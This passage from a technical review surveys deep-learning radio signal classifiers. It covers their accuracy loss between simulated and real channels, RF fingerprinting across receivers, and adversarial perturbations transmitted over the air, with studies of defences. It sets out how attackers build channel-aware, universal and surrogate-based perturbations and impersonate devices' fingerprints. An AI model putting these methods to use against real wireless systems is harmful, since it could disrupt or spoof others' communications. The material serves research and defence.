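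Han and colleagues' experiment gives a(A→A) and a(A→B) but not a(B→B), so it doesn't show how much of the 33 points came from mismatch. An older study, O'Shea, Roy and Clancy's *Over the Air Deep Learning Based Radio Signal Classification* (2017), did train on impaired signals. It used 24 modulation types and windows of 1,024 samples, and trained a residual network (a deep convolutional network with shortcuts between its layers) for each of several simulated channels. When they tested each network on its own channel at high SNR, accuracy ranged from about 59% to about 80%, with fading responsible for the low end. Random frequency offsets raised accuracy above that of a network trained and tested with noise alone. The paper attributes this to a regularizing effect, in which signals that spin by different amounts make it harder for the network to memorize accidental details.

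Frequency offset therefore seems to be mainly a problem of mismatch between training and test conditions, while severe fading also destroys information. This fits the physics, since the rotation caused by an offset can be reversed but a deep fade under noise cannot. The comparison is rough because the two studies use different signals and the older one draws its offsets at random instead of fixing them. Training on an impairment also doesn't help every kind of classifier. O'Shea, Roy and Clancy also trained decision trees on 28 hand-designed statistics of each window. The trees' accuracy fell under both offset and fading, from about 61% in the best case to 45% in the worst.

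### From simulated to transmitted signals

O'Shea, Roy and Clancy then sent the same 24 modulation types between two software radios in a laboratory, at 900 MHz and an SNR of about 10 dB, and recorded 1.44 million windows. A network trained on 80% of these recordings classified 95.6% of the rest correctly. Networks trained on a million simulated windows scored between 84% and 96% on simulated test signals, but only 64% to 80% on the transmitted ones. Since training on the recordings gave 95.6%, the transmitted signals were no harder to classify than the simulated ones, and practically the whole loss came from the mismatch between simulated and transmitted signals.

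Retraining only the last layers of each network on 120,000 labelled recordings recovered about 10 percentage points of the lost accuracy. The best network had trained on simulated signals with a small frequency offset. The paper reports that its accuracy fell from 94% on simulated signals to 87% on transmitted ones, but doesn't make clear whether the 87% came before or after retraining. It was probably after, because no network exceeded 80% on transmitted signals before retraining.

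Networks trained on harsher simulated channels did worse on the transmitted signals. The two radios stood next to each other and had very stable oscillators, so the real channel was mild and did not match the strong fading used in training. The experiment included no difficult channels, so it provides limited evidence about them. Even the 95.6% comes from training and test recordings made with the same pair of radios.

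Later results differ considerably. In *Deep Learning for Over-the-Air* (2019), networks trained in simulation were of limited use on a software-radio link, and fine-tuning on measured signals improved them greatly, with or without a line of sight. But a large loss of accuracy is not inevitable. *RF Signal Classification with Synthetic Training Data and its Real-World Performance* (2022) reports up to 95% accuracy on real signals in 20 classes for a network trained only on synthetic data. The choice of classes may explain some of the difference. Many of the errors in O'Shea, Roy and Clancy's work were between similar classes, such as high-order QAM types or AM with and without a carrier, and a network can tolerate more distortion when fewer classes are this similar.

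Fine-tuning needs labelled recordings from the new channel, which a receiver that monitors unknown transmitters doesn't have. Ali, Li and Zhang (2025), in *Signal Classification Recovery Across Domains Using Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, tried to manage with unlabelled ones. They trained a network on simulated BPSK, QPSK, 8APSK and 16-QAM and adapted it to transmitted signals by minimizing

L + λD

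where L is the usual loss on the labelled simulated signals, D measures how much the network's internal features differ between simulated and transmitted signals, and λ sets the balance. They compared five methods of reducing the difference. One compares the covariances of the two sets of features. Another trains a second network to guess from the features whether a signal came from the simulation, and trains the main network to make that guess fail. Ali and colleagues report consistent gains over the unadapted network, including when the SNR changed along with the channel.

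This kind of adaptation can make the two sets of features look alike overall without matching transmitted QPSK to simulated QPSK, and more unlabelled data would not fix that. If an echo has made transmitted QPSK resemble 16-QAM, the alignment may pair it with simulated 16-QAM, and without labels nothing in the formula penalizes the error. Four fairly distinct modulation types are a milder test of this risk than the 24 in the older study.

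### Fingerprints on new channels and receivers

RF fingerprinting loses more accuracy when the channel changes, because the hardware differences it relies on are small compared with the channel's effects. *Deep Learning based Cross-Receiver Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification Under Varying Channels* cites an earlier paper, *Exposing the Fingerprint* (2020) by Al-Shawabka, Restuccia and colleagues, for a fall in accuracy from 85% to 9% when the training and test data came from different environments. Accuracy can also fall over time, even if nothing in the room moves. A transmitter's frequency offset helps to identify it, but oscillators drift, so a network that relies on the offset may fail on a later day. The cross-receiver study therefore removes the offset.

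The study simulated 12 Wi-Fi transmitters. It trained the same network on four representations of the signal, using a single receiver, an SNR of 30 dB and one channel. That channel had Rician fading and three paths with delays of 0, 60 and 220 nanoseconds. On it, all four versions exceeded 85% accuracy once the SNR was above 21 dB. They also stayed accurate when the fading changed from Rician to Rayleigh with the same delays.

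With a new set of delays (four paths at 0, 70, 130 and 270 nanoseconds), however, the networks that received I/Q samples lost more than 45 points at 30 dB, whether or not the receiver had first corrected the frequency offset. The network that received the signal's spectrum lost 5 to 8 points. The path gains in the simulation change at random from frame to frame, so the networks had trained on many different gains but only one set of delays. That may be why Rayleigh fading reduced accuracy so little here and so much in the test by Han and colleagues.

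Accuracy with the fourth representation, which the study proposes, varied by no more than 1.6 points across all four channels at 30 dB. Wi-Fi divides its band into narrow subcarriers, here 312.5 kHz apart. The receiver takes a part of the frame that is the same in every transmission, adds its two repeated halves to reduce noise, and divides the value on each subcarrier by the value on its neighbour. The channel's gain is nearly the same on both, so it cancels. A delay of 270 nanoseconds gives a coherence bandwidth of 1.85 MHz, or about six subcarriers, which leaves some margin. A delay of 1.6 microseconds would shrink it to a single subcarrier, and the cancellation would no longer be reliable. A modulation classifier could not use this method directly because it doesn't know the transmitted symbols.

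Changing the receiver hurt all four versions, even on the training channel at 30 dB:

| Input to the network | Training receiver | Second receiver | Third receiver |
|---|---|---|---|
| I/Q samples | 95.2% | 55.4% | 42.7% |
| I/Q samples, frequency offset corrected | 89.8% | 63.9% | 50.6% |
| Spectrum | 92.8% | 66.6% | 52.5% |
| Ratios of neighbouring subcarriers | 96.8% | 69.2% | 57.9% |

Accuracy with the ratios, which had stayed high on new channels, fell by 28 and 39 points. Dividing by a neighbouring value does not remove the mirror image of the signal that the receiver's I/Q imbalance adds.

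The differences between the receivers were small in absolute terms. When researchers fed the same signal to the receivers by cable, the errors relative to the first receiver's output were about 21 dB weaker than the signal for the second receiver and about 18 dB weaker for the third. These errors are close in strength to the perturbation recommended for benchmarking attacks, which is 20 dB below the signal, although nobody designed them to do harm. Random noise of similar power lowers accuracy much less. At SNRs just above 21 dB, every version was still more than 85% accurate on the training receiver. A consistent error shifts every signal in a similar way, and can move one transmitter's fingerprint towards another's.

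The correction for a new receiver uses one high-quality transmitter, connected by cable to both the old receiver and the new one. A small network learns to turn the new receiver's samples into those the old one would have produced. This reduced the error to about 31 dB below the signal. Combined with the subcarrier ratios, it raised accuracy to at least 90% at an SNR of 24 dB for both new receivers on all four channels. The method doesn't require new recordings from all 12 transmitters, but it does need the old receiver's response, which an operator has to record while that receiver still works. Real receivers may also differ in ways that the simulation's equations leave out.

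### Whether wider training data solves the problem

If mismatch causes most of the loss, the natural response is to train on more kinds of channel. Trudeau, Chun and colleagues (2026) tested several ways of doing this in *Measure Once, Train Often*, training networks on eight synthetic modulation types and testing them on transmitted signals. In one comparison, they kept the network the same and changed only what they added to the training signals: noise, Rayleigh fading, Rician fading, random filters that imitate echoes, or simulated hardware faults.

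With the default settings of a common software package, the fading models and random filters helped somewhat, but accuracy levelled off at a middling value as SNR rose. Noise alone helped only slightly, except at low SNR. Simulated hardware faults did best of the five at moderate and high SNR. Trudeau and colleagues then adjusted the fading models and filters to suit the laboratory, for example by matching the spread of its echo delays, and accuracy rose substantially. The training channels therefore had to resemble the real one as well as vary, which agrees with the earlier finding that harsh simulated fading made transfer to a gentle channel worse.

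Their own method uses channel measurements from the site. A transmitter sends a known wideband signal, the receiver works out the channel's response from what arrives, and a program passes synthetic signals of every class through a collection of these responses. In an indoor laboratory, accuracy rose from roughly 40% without measurements to between 60% and 70% with one to five, and to about 80% with 100 to 250. A smaller convolutional network reached only about 65% in the same room with several hundred measurements. On a cable link, which has hardly any echoes, the stronger network's accuracy levelled off in the low nineties.

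A small number of measurements is enough because the responses in one room resemble each other. In the laboratory, three basic patterns accounted for 90% of their variation. The collection can also be reused for new signals. Trudeau and colleagues later added 802.11b Wi-Fi as a ninth class without recording it on site for training, and the retrained network correctly classified about 82% of its windows at 30 dB. The size of the main improvement is unclear because the abstract gives it as up to 51% of the accuracy lost between synthetic and real signals, while the results section describes 51% as a rise in accuracy. The 80% accuracy reached in the laboratory is still well below the 95% or more that such networks reach on synthetic benchmarks. Without a network trained on recordings from that room for comparison, it is impossible to tell how much of the remaining gap is due to mismatch and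 how much to lost information.

Measuring the channel response takes only seconds per site, but someone has to bring a transmitter and a receiver there. For a network operator this is a small expense. For a regulator or an eavesdropper it may be impossible, because the response depends on the transmitter's location, and they usually don't know where an unknown transmitter is. Training on a variety of simulated channels avoids the visit but needs more data, because a training set of fixed size that covers ten times as many conditions has a tenth as many windows for each. In experiments by O'Shea, Roy and Clancy, accuracy at high SNR was close to chance until the training set had 4,000 to 8,000 windows, and then improved by 5 to 20% with each doubling up to about a million.

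Training a fingerprinting network with random I/Q imbalance should help it work with a new receiver, but it also makes the network insensitive to the transmitters' own imbalance, which helps to identify them. The cable calibration avoids this problem because it corrects the particular faults of one receiver without making the network insensitive to I/Q imbalance in general.

Most combinations of impairments remain untested in these studies. Han and colleagues add one impairment at a time, so their results do not show whether an offset and fading together reduce accuracy by more than the sum of their separate effects. None of their conditions includes amplifier compression. The cross-receiver study does combine new channels with new receivers and includes amplifier distortion, but its Doppler shift is at most 25 Hz, which corresponds to walking pace at its carrier frequency of 5.765 GHz. Trudeau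 and colleagues correct the frequency offset before they store a response, and each stored response is a fixed linear filter, so it cannot reproduce a channel that changes within a window or an amplifier that compresses strong signals. They also report no test of one site's measurements at another site. None of these experiments comes close to the conditions possible on a satellite link, which could combine a Doppler shift of tens of kilohertz, an amplifier near saturation and a receiver absent from the network's training data.

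## Simulated attacks that pass through a channel

An attacker who could write directly into a classifier's input could defeat it with a weak perturbation. Flowers and colleagues tested this case on RML2016.10a with a network much like VT-CNN2. An FGSM perturbation 10 dB weaker than the signal pushed accuracy below the 9% expected from random guessing. Accuracy can fall below chance because the perturbation is designed to move each window out of its correct class. Gaussian noise had to be about 8 dB stronger than the perturbation, or roughly six times as powerful, to do the same damage.

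Flowers and colleagues trained three copies of the network on windows of 128, 256 and 512 samples. Without an attack, the longest window gave the best accuracy, but the ranking reversed once the perturbation was less than 15 dB below the signal. A longer window contains more of the signal and also more of the perturbation's energy.

A transmitted perturbation has to keep its effect after the channel has changed it. To first order, a received perturbation d raises the network's loss by g·d, where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. The channel can weaken d or turn it away from g. It can also change the legitimate signal, which changes g.

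### A transmitter that perturbs its own signal

Flowers and colleagues simulated the self-protect case with noise, frequency offset and timing errors at the eavesdropper. They mentioned that an amplifier could distort the perturbation, but they did not simulate amplifier distortion or fading.

To test frequency offset, they used a network trained on five digital modulation types with offsets of up to 1% of the sampling rate. An offset of 0.1% raised its accuracy on attacked signals by about 10%, at SNRs of both 10 and 20 dB. This offset is 0.001 cycles per sample, or 1,000 Hz at one million samples a second, about four times the Doppler shift of the car in the earlier example. It turns the phase by 46 degrees over a window of 128 samples.

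The offset rotates the signal and the perturbation together, so the perturbation keeps its position relative to every symbol, but the gradient changes. The transmitter computed g for the unrotated window, and a network can label rotated windows correctly even if the directions in which it is vulnerable do not rotate with them.

Timing errors had a similar effect. When the eavesdropper's window started four samples (half a symbol) late, accuracy on attacked signals rose by as much as 20% with a perturbation 12 dB below the signal. Delays of more than one symbol weakened the attack little further. After a four-sample delay, 124 of the 128 samples still carry the perturbation designed for them, but each is at a different position in the window, and the network's response depends on position. The transmitter cannot prevent this, because the eavesdropper chooses where its windows begin.

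Noise at the eavesdropper weakened the attack on three of the four modulation types tested. With a perturbation 8 dB below a BPSK signal, an eavesdropper with a very clean recording was wrong nearly every time, but one with an SNR of 10 dB was still right 20% of the time. In one attacked BPSK window, noise with about half the perturbation's power restored the correct label on average, but it did not do so in the 8PSK and 16-QAM windows that Flowers and colleagues examined.

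Flowers and colleagues also measured what the perturbation costs the intended receiver:

| Modulation | Result at the eavesdropper | Cost to the intended link |
|---|---|---|
| BPSK, perturbation 8 dB below the signal | 20% accuracy at an SNR of 10 dB | about 2 dB more transmit power for the same bit error rate |
| BPSK, 4 dB below | about 0% accuracy | about 4 dB more power |
| QPSK | below 20% accuracy | 4 dB more power |
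| 8PSK | below 20% accuracy | bit errors even without noise, so the link needs error-correcting codes |
| 16-QAM, 4 dB below | often less affected than the intended receiver | about 16% of bits wrong even without noise |

The spacing of the constellation points roughly explains this pattern. If the average signal amplitude is 1, a received point has to move by 1 to cross into a neighbour's region in BPSK, by 0.71 in QPSK, by 0.38 in 8PSK and by 0.32 in 16-QAM. A perturbation 4 dB below the signal has an amplitude of 0.63, which is too small to cause errors by itself in BPSK or QPSK but large enough in the other two. At 8 dB below, its amplitude is 0.40, which is just enough for 8PSK, and Flowers and colleagues found bit errors in that case. Hiding the modulation type therefore causes fewer bit errors in slow, robust signals than in fast ones.

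More power did not always make the attack more effective. A moderate perturbation made the network assign a non-QAM label to a 16-QAM window. As the power rose further, the network returned to QAM labels and ended up scoring 64-QAM only slightly above the correct 16-QAM.

### A separate attacker who knows the channel

Kim and colleagues simulated the harder case, in which the perturbation comes from another radio. They attacked VT-CNN2 on RML2016.10a, mostly at an SNR of 10 dB. The attacker's channel had Rayleigh fading, power loss with distance, and random shadowing by obstacles. At low PNR, the attack of Sadeghi and Larsson, which assumes that the perturbation arrives unchanged, barely reduced accuracy. Perturbations designed for the actual channel reduced it much more at the same PNR. Kim and colleagues show these accuracies only as curves.

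The first-order formula explains the difference. The received perturbation is Hₐδ, so the attacker tries to maximise g·Hₐδ within a limit on the energy of δ. The best δ gives each sample the opposite phase to its channel gain, which cancels the channel's phase rotation, and puts more power into samples where the gain is high.

The attacker could instead divide each sample of the perturbation by the channel's gain, so that it arrives with exactly the intended shape. This did considerably worse in the simulation because it wastes power on samples that the channel weakens. If the channel has a gain of 1 on one sample and 0.1 on another, delivering equal amplitudes takes a hundred times as much power on the second sample, or 99% of the total. That leaves little power to strengthen the perturbation as a whole, and its received strength matters as well as its direction.

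Kim and colleagues then added a second receiver, with its own classifier and its own channel from the attacker. A perturbation designed for the first receiver had no effect on the second. This suggests that networked sensors could compare their labels and treat disagreement as a warning. The check would not stop an attacker who knows both channels, because a single perturbation that Kim and colleagues designed for the two channels jointly fooled both classifiers at once.

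The PNR values in these experiments are hard to convert into transmit power because the paper does not specify whether they count the perturbation's power before or after the channel loss. If the channel formula is taken literally, it multiplies the amplitude by 0.002 at the simulated distance, a loss of 54 dB.

### A new gain for every sample

How far these results apply to real links depends on how the simulated channel changes within a window. Kim and colleagues use a diagonal channel matrix, which leaves out echoes but lets each sample have its own gain. They state the distribution of each gain, but not whether the gains of neighbouring samples are related. The simplest reading of their notation is that they draw each gain independently.

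Their results support part of this reading. If all 128 gains in a window were equal, dividing by the gain and matching its phase would produce the same perturbation after the attacker scaled it to the power limit, and the two attacks would perform equally well. The attacks performed differently, so the gains must have varied considerably within a window, though this doesn't prove that they were independent.

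The gain of a real channel rarely changes completely from one sample to the next. For the car driving towards a reflecting wall, the coherence time is about 500 samples at one million samples a second, or about 2,000 by the looser convention. A complete change between samples would require a coherence time of about a microsecond, which corresponds to a Doppler spread of about 250 kHz. At 2.4 GHz, a vehicle would need to travel at more than 15 km/s to cause this, about twice the speed of a satellite in low Earth orbit.

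The difference matters most for an attacker who doesn't know the channel. Independent gains alter each sample of the perturbation differently. On average, only about 9% of its amplitude (one part in √128) still points in the intended direction, so it acts like ordinary noise. A slow channel instead rotates the whole perturbation by a single unknown angle θ. The perturbation's effect on the loss is proportional to cos θ, which is at least one half for a third of all angles. An attacker who tried four versions, each turned by a further 90 degrees, would always have one within 45 degrees of the right angle, which would keep at least 71% of its effect. Channel-unaware attacks may therefore fail in this simulation partly because the simulated channel changes unrealistically fast.

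For an attacker who does know the channel, a real attack might be easier to prepare than the simulated one but less dependable. The model requires the attacker to know 128 gains for every window, while a slow, flat channel requires only one complex number, which stays valid for several windows. But the model's independent gains average out, so the simulated attacker never loses a whole window to a deep fade, as would sometimes happen in slow Rayleigh fading.

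### Attackers with less information

The strongest attacks assume that the attacker knows the network, the channel and the exact signal that the receiver is about to get. Kim and colleagues removed these assumptions one by one. In their simulation, knowing the channel helped the attacker more than knowing the signal. An attacker who knew the exact channel but not the signal built one general-purpose perturbation from 40 windows recorded earlier. It did more damage than a perturbation designed for the exact signal by an attacker who knew only the statistics of the channel. The fast fading probably exaggerates this result too, because many gains with random phases average to zero, which leaves an attacker who has only statistics with almost no basis for designing a perturbation.

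An attacker who cannot inspect the target network has to design the perturbation on a substitute, or surrogate, network. When Kim and colleagues gave the surrogate one more hidden layer than the target, the attack was no better at high perturbation-to-noise ratios (PNR) than one that ignored the channel.

Zhang, Krunz and Ditzler (2024), in *Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning-Based Classifiers of Wireless Signals*, studied mismatches between surrogate and target models in more detail, with fewer obstacles on the radio path. On VT-CNN2, attacks built using a surrogate with the same layers but different random starting values or numbers of filters were nearly as harmful as attacks built with full knowledge of the target. Larger differences in structure weakened the attacks, but they were still more harmful than noise of equal power.

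Zhang and colleagues also attacked networks that distinguish Wi-Fi, LTE and 5G signals. Without an attack, the convolutional network was the most accurate, at 97% compared with about 91% for three recurrent networks, but it was the least accurate under strong perturbations. Attacks transferred least well between the convolutional network and the recurrent ones. They report that weak perturbations still reduced accuracy significantly when they were not synchronised with the signal or were present for only part of the time. Their channel from the attacker to the receiver adds noise but no fading.

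The surrogate can also differ from the target because it trained on different signals. The attacker's receiver is in a different place, so it records the same transmitter through a different channel. *Channel Effects on Surrogate Models of Adversarial Attacks against Wireless Signal Classifiers* (Kim, Sagduyu and colleagues, 2020) simulates a radio that listens for a QPSK transmitter and transmits only when the frequency seems free. The radio's network uses 16 I/Q samples to decide between "signal" and "noise". The attacker tries to make an occupied frequency look free so that the radio transmits on top of the other signal.

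Training the surrogate on signals received through a different channel from the target's severely limited the attack. With the distance from the attacker to the target fixed, the attacker's best success rate fell as it moved away from the QPSK transmitter. The attacker did better at half the distance from the transmitter at which the surrogate's training signals had the same statistics as the target's, which suggests that clean training data can matter more than matching data.

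Extra power could not make up for a poor surrogate. Success rose with the PNR up to a point and then fell, because this attack has to cancel part of the signal, and too strong a perturbation is itself detectable as a signal. Success fell further when the attacker also used its own recording in place of the target's actual input.

Adding layers to the surrogate made almost no difference here, unlike in the modulation experiment. This task has two classes and 16 samples, whereas the modulation task has eleven classes and 128 samples, so neither result is a safe guide to other classifiers. The surrogate study also still assumes that the attacker knows its channel to the target exactly. Kim and colleagues expect echoes and Doppler shift to widen the gap between surrogate and target, but they did not simulate either.

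### Perturbations built to tolerate the channel

An attacker can also look for a perturbation that works across many signals, and so depends less on exact knowledge. In *Generalized Wireless Adversarial Deep Learning*, by Restuccia, D’Oro and colleagues (2020), the attacker has full access to the network but cannot measure the legitimate transmitter's channel, so it optimizes one short waveform over a set of recorded inputs and transmits it repeatedly. The waveform does not have to line up exactly with the legitimate signal.

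They tested the attack on the 24-class successor to RML2016.10a, using a network that was 60% accurate before the attack. Without fading on the attacker's channel, the attack reduced accuracy to about a third of its original level. With simulated Rayleigh fading and a strong received perturbation, it still halved the accuracy. Fading therefore weakened the attack, but much less than it weakened the channel-unaware attack in the simulation by Kim and colleagues.

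A repeated waveform has a physical advantage that may help explain this. A pattern that repeats every two samples is the sum of a constant and an alternating sequence, which are two pure tones. A channel with fixed echoes changes only the strength and phase of each tone, so two complex numbers describe its whole effect on the perturbation. A time shift has equally little effect. However, such a pattern cannot be concentrated on the samples to which the network is most sensitive.

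Restuccia and colleagues also attacked RF fingerprinting, using real transmissions from 500 Wi-Fi devices. For the ten devices that the network identified best, accuracy fell from 70% to 20% in some cases. In another attack, a device on the network's list filtered its transmissions to pass as a different one. This attack succeeded in 28%, 35% and 62% of attempts against three of the well-identified devices. Devices that the network identified badly could hardly be imitated, presumably because the network had never learned a distinct fingerprint for the attacker to copy.

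The paper's mathematical formulation includes echoes and a limit on the bit error rate, but the paper does not specify how many echoes the simulated fading had, and it reports no bit error rates because the recordings were fixed. It also labels perturbation strengths as low, medium or high without relating them to the signal's power, so they cannot be compared with the decibel figures of Flowers and colleagues.

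This study, the one by Flowers and colleagues, and the two by Kim and colleagues do not give the perturbation its own Doppler shift or pass it through an amplifier model. Amplifier compression could matter particularly for the channel-aware attack, which puts the most power where the channel gain is highest. The strongest of 128 independent Rayleigh gains has on average about 5.4 times the mean power, so the attacker's amplifier would need about 7 dB of headroom to transmit the peaks undistorted, even if the network were equally sensitive to every sample. A slow channel would not create these peaks, because its gain is the same for the whole window.

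### Adversarial training

The usual trained defence is adversarial training, in which a network learns from attacked signals with their correct labels. In its standard form it solves a min-max problem:

min_θ E [ max_{‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε} L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

Here f_θ is the network with parameters θ, x is a training window with correct label y, L is the loss, and E is the average over the training data. The inner maximization finds the most harmful perturbation of norm ε or less for the current network. The outer minimization adjusts θ to reduce the average loss under these perturbations. Each change to θ changes which perturbation is worst, so training must keep recomputing it.

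Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so training uses an approximation such as several steps of PGD. If the approximation is poor, the network may learn to resist the perturbations it trained on while staying vulnerable to others. A convincing test therefore needs an adaptive attack, designed with full knowledge of the defence. For example, Flowers and colleagues suggest that a receiver could classify several copies of a signal with different time and frequency shifts, because these shifts weaken FGSM. An adaptive attacker would look for a perturbation that works on average across those shifts.

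For a radio link, x + δ in the formula becomes Hₜx + Hₐδ + n. Training against perturbations added directly to the input also covers those that pass through the attacker's channel Hₐ, because the inner maximization includes every perturbation with a received norm of at most ε. The defender must choose ε according to received power, which may be high if the attacker is close. The legitimate channel Hₜ is harder to deal with than Hₐ, because training makes the network resistant around the windows in the training data, and a new channel can move the signal far from all of them.

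Ordinary adversarial training also uses a single perturbation strength. Zhang and colleagues found that a classifier trained for one attack setting did not work well in others, and proposed a two-step defence. They first train several classifiers, each on perturbations of a different strength. When a signal arrives, another network estimates the perturbation's strength, which may be zero, and passes the signal to the matching classifier. They report that this raises accuracy by up to 50%, and by 30 to 50% compared with conventional adversarial training.

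According to Zhang and colleagues, the gain of up to 50% holds even when the attacker has perfect knowledge of the defender and a relatively large power budget. However, their description of the attacker's knowledge covers the classifier and its training data but not the estimator. An adaptive attack would have to target both steps at once, for example with a perturbation that looks weak to the estimator but defeats the classifier for weak perturbations. The Wi-Fi, LTE and 5G signals all come from a simulated channel that only adds noise, at an SNR of 15 dB, so gains on those signals do not show how the estimator would cope with fading, which might change a clean signal enough to resemble an attacked one.

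Owfi, Bamdad and colleagues (2025), in *Adapt under Attack and Domain Shift*, address new attacks and new channels together. Before deployment, they use meta-learning, which trains a network to adapt to a new task in a few further training steps. Each task uses perturbations from one attack method applied to one surrogate network. After deployment, the network adapts to the new signals with a method similar to one that Ali and colleagues compared, which trains a second network to compete with the first. Owfi and colleagues also use a few labelled signals from pilots, which should reduce the risk of aligning one modulation type with another but require a cooperative transmitter.

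The test includes a new channel, because the network trains on RML2016.10a and then has to classify seven of the same modulation types in the 24-class dataset, whose simulated channels are harsher. Owfi and colleagues report a significant improvement when the attack and the new channel are combined. However, the network adapts using signals from the new channel, so the result does not show how well it would perform on a channel it had not adapted to.

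In the final test, the attacks are less new to the network than the channel is. Owfi and colleagues combine five attack methods with eleven surrogate architectures, then use 50 of the 55 combinations for training and keep five for the final test. Each method appears in eleven combinations, so all five methods still appear in training. The test therefore measures how the network handles new pairings of method and surrogate, not how it handles an unfamiliar method.

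The attacks are not adaptive either. Owfi and colleagues compute all perturbations on surrogates, never on the defended network, in both training and the final test. This replaces the inner maximization with a search for perturbations that harm a different network. It matches their assumption that a real attacker has no access to the target, but an attacker who obtained a copy could aim directly at its remaining weaknesses. Such an attacker might also transmit while the network is adapting and so influence what it learns. The simulated attacker does have an advantage over a real one, because its perturbation reaches the receiver without fading or rotation.

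## Attacks transmitted between real radios

A simulated attack is only as realistic as its channel model. Tests with physical radios need no channel model and include the hardware's actual distortion. Sandler, Relich and colleagues (2022), in *Real-time Over-the-air Adversarial Perturbations for Digital Communications Deep Neural Networks*, used two software radios to attack a modulation classifier. In the same year, Restuccia and colleagues published a longer version of their paper that included tests of impersonation attempts between radios in an office. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Practical Vulnerabilities of Machine Learning-based Wireless Systems*, attacked a network that predicts radio channels. Each group called its work the first of its kind, so there was probably little earlier evidence from hardware.

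| Test | Radios | Distance and line of sight | Synchronization | What the attacker knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandler and colleagues, perturbation inside the signal | Ettus X300 sends to Ettus N200 at 5 GHz | 4 to 16 ft (1.2 to 4.9 m) with line of sight, and one test at 16 ft without | a cable joins the two clocks | the network, but not the channel |
| Sandler and colleagues, perturbation from a separate radio | X300 sends the perturbation, N200 sends and receives the signal | line of sight | random delay between signal and perturbation | the network, but not the channel |
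| Restuccia and colleagues, replayed signals | five legitimate USRP N210 radios and five attacking devices | within an office of about 208 m² | not needed, because the attacker sends the whole signal | recordings of the legitimate radios |
| Liu and colleagues | USRP X310 as client, another X310 as attacker, a four-antenna Wi-Fi router as target, at 5 GHz | 16 client positions in a room of 10 m by 7 m, with or without line of sight to the attacker | none, in time or frequency | the network and the attacker's own channel to the router |

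The papers on these four tests report no radio that moved while transmitting. The office antennas hung from the ceiling, and Liu and colleagues tested their client at one position after another.

### A perturbation inside the signal

Sandler and colleagues' classifier distinguishes the 24 modulation types in the successor to RML2016.10a, using windows of 1,024 samples. It was right 82.5% of the time on simulated signals at SNRs above 10 dB. It was trained only on simulated signals, with random noise and phase rotations added. The rotations were crucial for classifying transmitted signals.

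PGD computes a new perturbation for every window, which is too slow for a radio that handles ten million samples a second. Sandler and colleagues therefore prepared perturbations in advance, so the transmitter only has to add a stored waveform to its signal. A universal perturbation is a single waveform meant to work on any window, and a class-specific one is meant to work on any window of one modulation type.

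Accuracy was lower over a 4 ft radio link than in simulation, by 5.4% on clean signals and 3.7% on attacked ones. If the channel had removed the perturbation, accuracy on attacked signals would have risen. Sandler and colleagues attribute the drop to training the classifier only on simulated data. Over the longer distances, accuracy fell by less than another 1% on both kinds of signal, although the received signal weakened by 11.8 dB. Sandler and colleagues show the accuracies themselves only in graphs.

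A second experiment used digital signals with known bits, on which a newly trained network was over 99% accurate in simulation. The two controls were Gaussian noise as strong as the perturbation, and the perturbation with its samples shuffled, which kept its power but changed its pattern. Neither lowered accuracy substantially, so the harm came from the perturbation's pattern rather than its power.

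Because the transmitted bits were known, the researchers could also measure how the perturbation affected the intended receiver. With the perturbation 14 dB below the signal, or 4% of its power, the share of wrong bits was less than 1% higher than with equally strong noise. The simple receiver in this test found the timing and phase by comparing the received signal with the transmitted one, which a real receiver would not have.

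In these tests, one antenna transmitted both the signal and the perturbation, which is the self-protect case. The channel weakens both and shifts their phase equally, so the perturbation stays 14 dB below the signal at any distance. The results show that such a transmitter can deceive a nearby eavesdropper, but the tests did not cover a perturbation that reaches the receiver through a different channel from the signal.

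Conditions on the link were also close to ideal. Quadrupling the distance in empty space weakens a signal by 12 dB, close to the measured 11.8 dB, which suggests that reflections contributed little. An echo travelling 10 m further than the direct wave would arrive 33 nanoseconds late, giving a coherence bandwidth of 15 MHz, wider than the 10 MHz signal. Sandler and colleagues give no separate figure for the test without line of sight, and they leave such channels to future work.

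The clock cable removed carrier frequency offset, which was outside the study's scope. Without the cable, an oscillator error of one part in a million at 5 GHz would shift the carrier by 5,000 Hz. At ten million samples a second, that offset would rotate the phase by half a cycle in each window.

Noise was probably weak too, because the link was only a few metres long. In the paper's simulations, universal and class-specific perturbations, which are prepared in advance, lost all their effect once enough noise was added after them. PGD perturbations still worked when the noise was as strong as the perturbation. The short link therefore avoided the conditions in which the prepared perturbations would be expected to fail.

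### Why a separate radio could succeed without knowing the channel

Sandler and colleagues also sent the perturbation from a separate radio, with a random delay relative to the signal. They had only two radios, so the N200 transmitted and received the legitimate signal on separate antennas while the X300 transmitted the perturbation. The attack was only moderately less effective.

This appears to contradict the simulations by Kim and colleagues, in which attacks that ignored the channel barely worked. *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Modulation Classifier over Wireless Channels* (2020) also reports simulations, although its title includes "over-the-air". The separate radio did not share the signal's channel, so a shared channel cannot explain the difference.

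On a short, stationary link with a clear line of sight, the attacker's channel is close to a single gain for the whole window. The attacker doesn't know the phase θ of that gain. Leaving aside the change in strength, and writing x for the legitimate signal as it arrives, the receiver gets

x + e^{jθ}δ = e^{jθ}(e^{−jθ}x + δ)

The right-hand side is the original perturbation added to a rotated signal, with the whole sum then rotated again. The classifier had trained on randomly rotated signals, so this outer rotation should hardly affect its answer. Sandler and colleagues had also rotated the signals at random while computing the perturbation, a step they found crucial for transmission. The perturbation should therefore work whatever the phase of x, and so for any θ, even though they had not measured the channel.

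The argument holds only if one angle applies to the whole window, which apparently was not true in the simulation by Kim and colleagues.

Received power may also explain some of the difference. Sandler and colleagues don't report the SNR at the receiver, but the link was so short that the SNR was probably well above the 10 dB used in most of the simulations. The same perturbation would then have a higher PNR.

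The hardware result shows that an attacker doesn't need channel measurements when the channel is nearly constant across the window and the perturbation arrives with enough power. It therefore doesn't refute the simulation.

### A room where the channel mattered

The experiment by Liu and colleagues comes closer to the conditions in the simulation. Their target, FIRE, is a channel predictor, not a classifier. A base station with several antennas needs to know the channel to each client so it can aim its transmissions. FIRE measures the channel from the client to the base station and predicts the channel in the opposite direction, which uses a different frequency. While the client sends a publicly known preamble, the attacker transmits a perturbation that makes the base station measure the channel wrongly.

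Prediction quality is expressed as an SNR, with the prediction error as the noise. Without an attack it was 17.8 dB, so the error had about a sixtieth of the channel's power. The attack lowered this SNR by about 4.1 dB on average, which would cut the client's data rate by 27%. The perturbation had less than 5% of the client's signal power.

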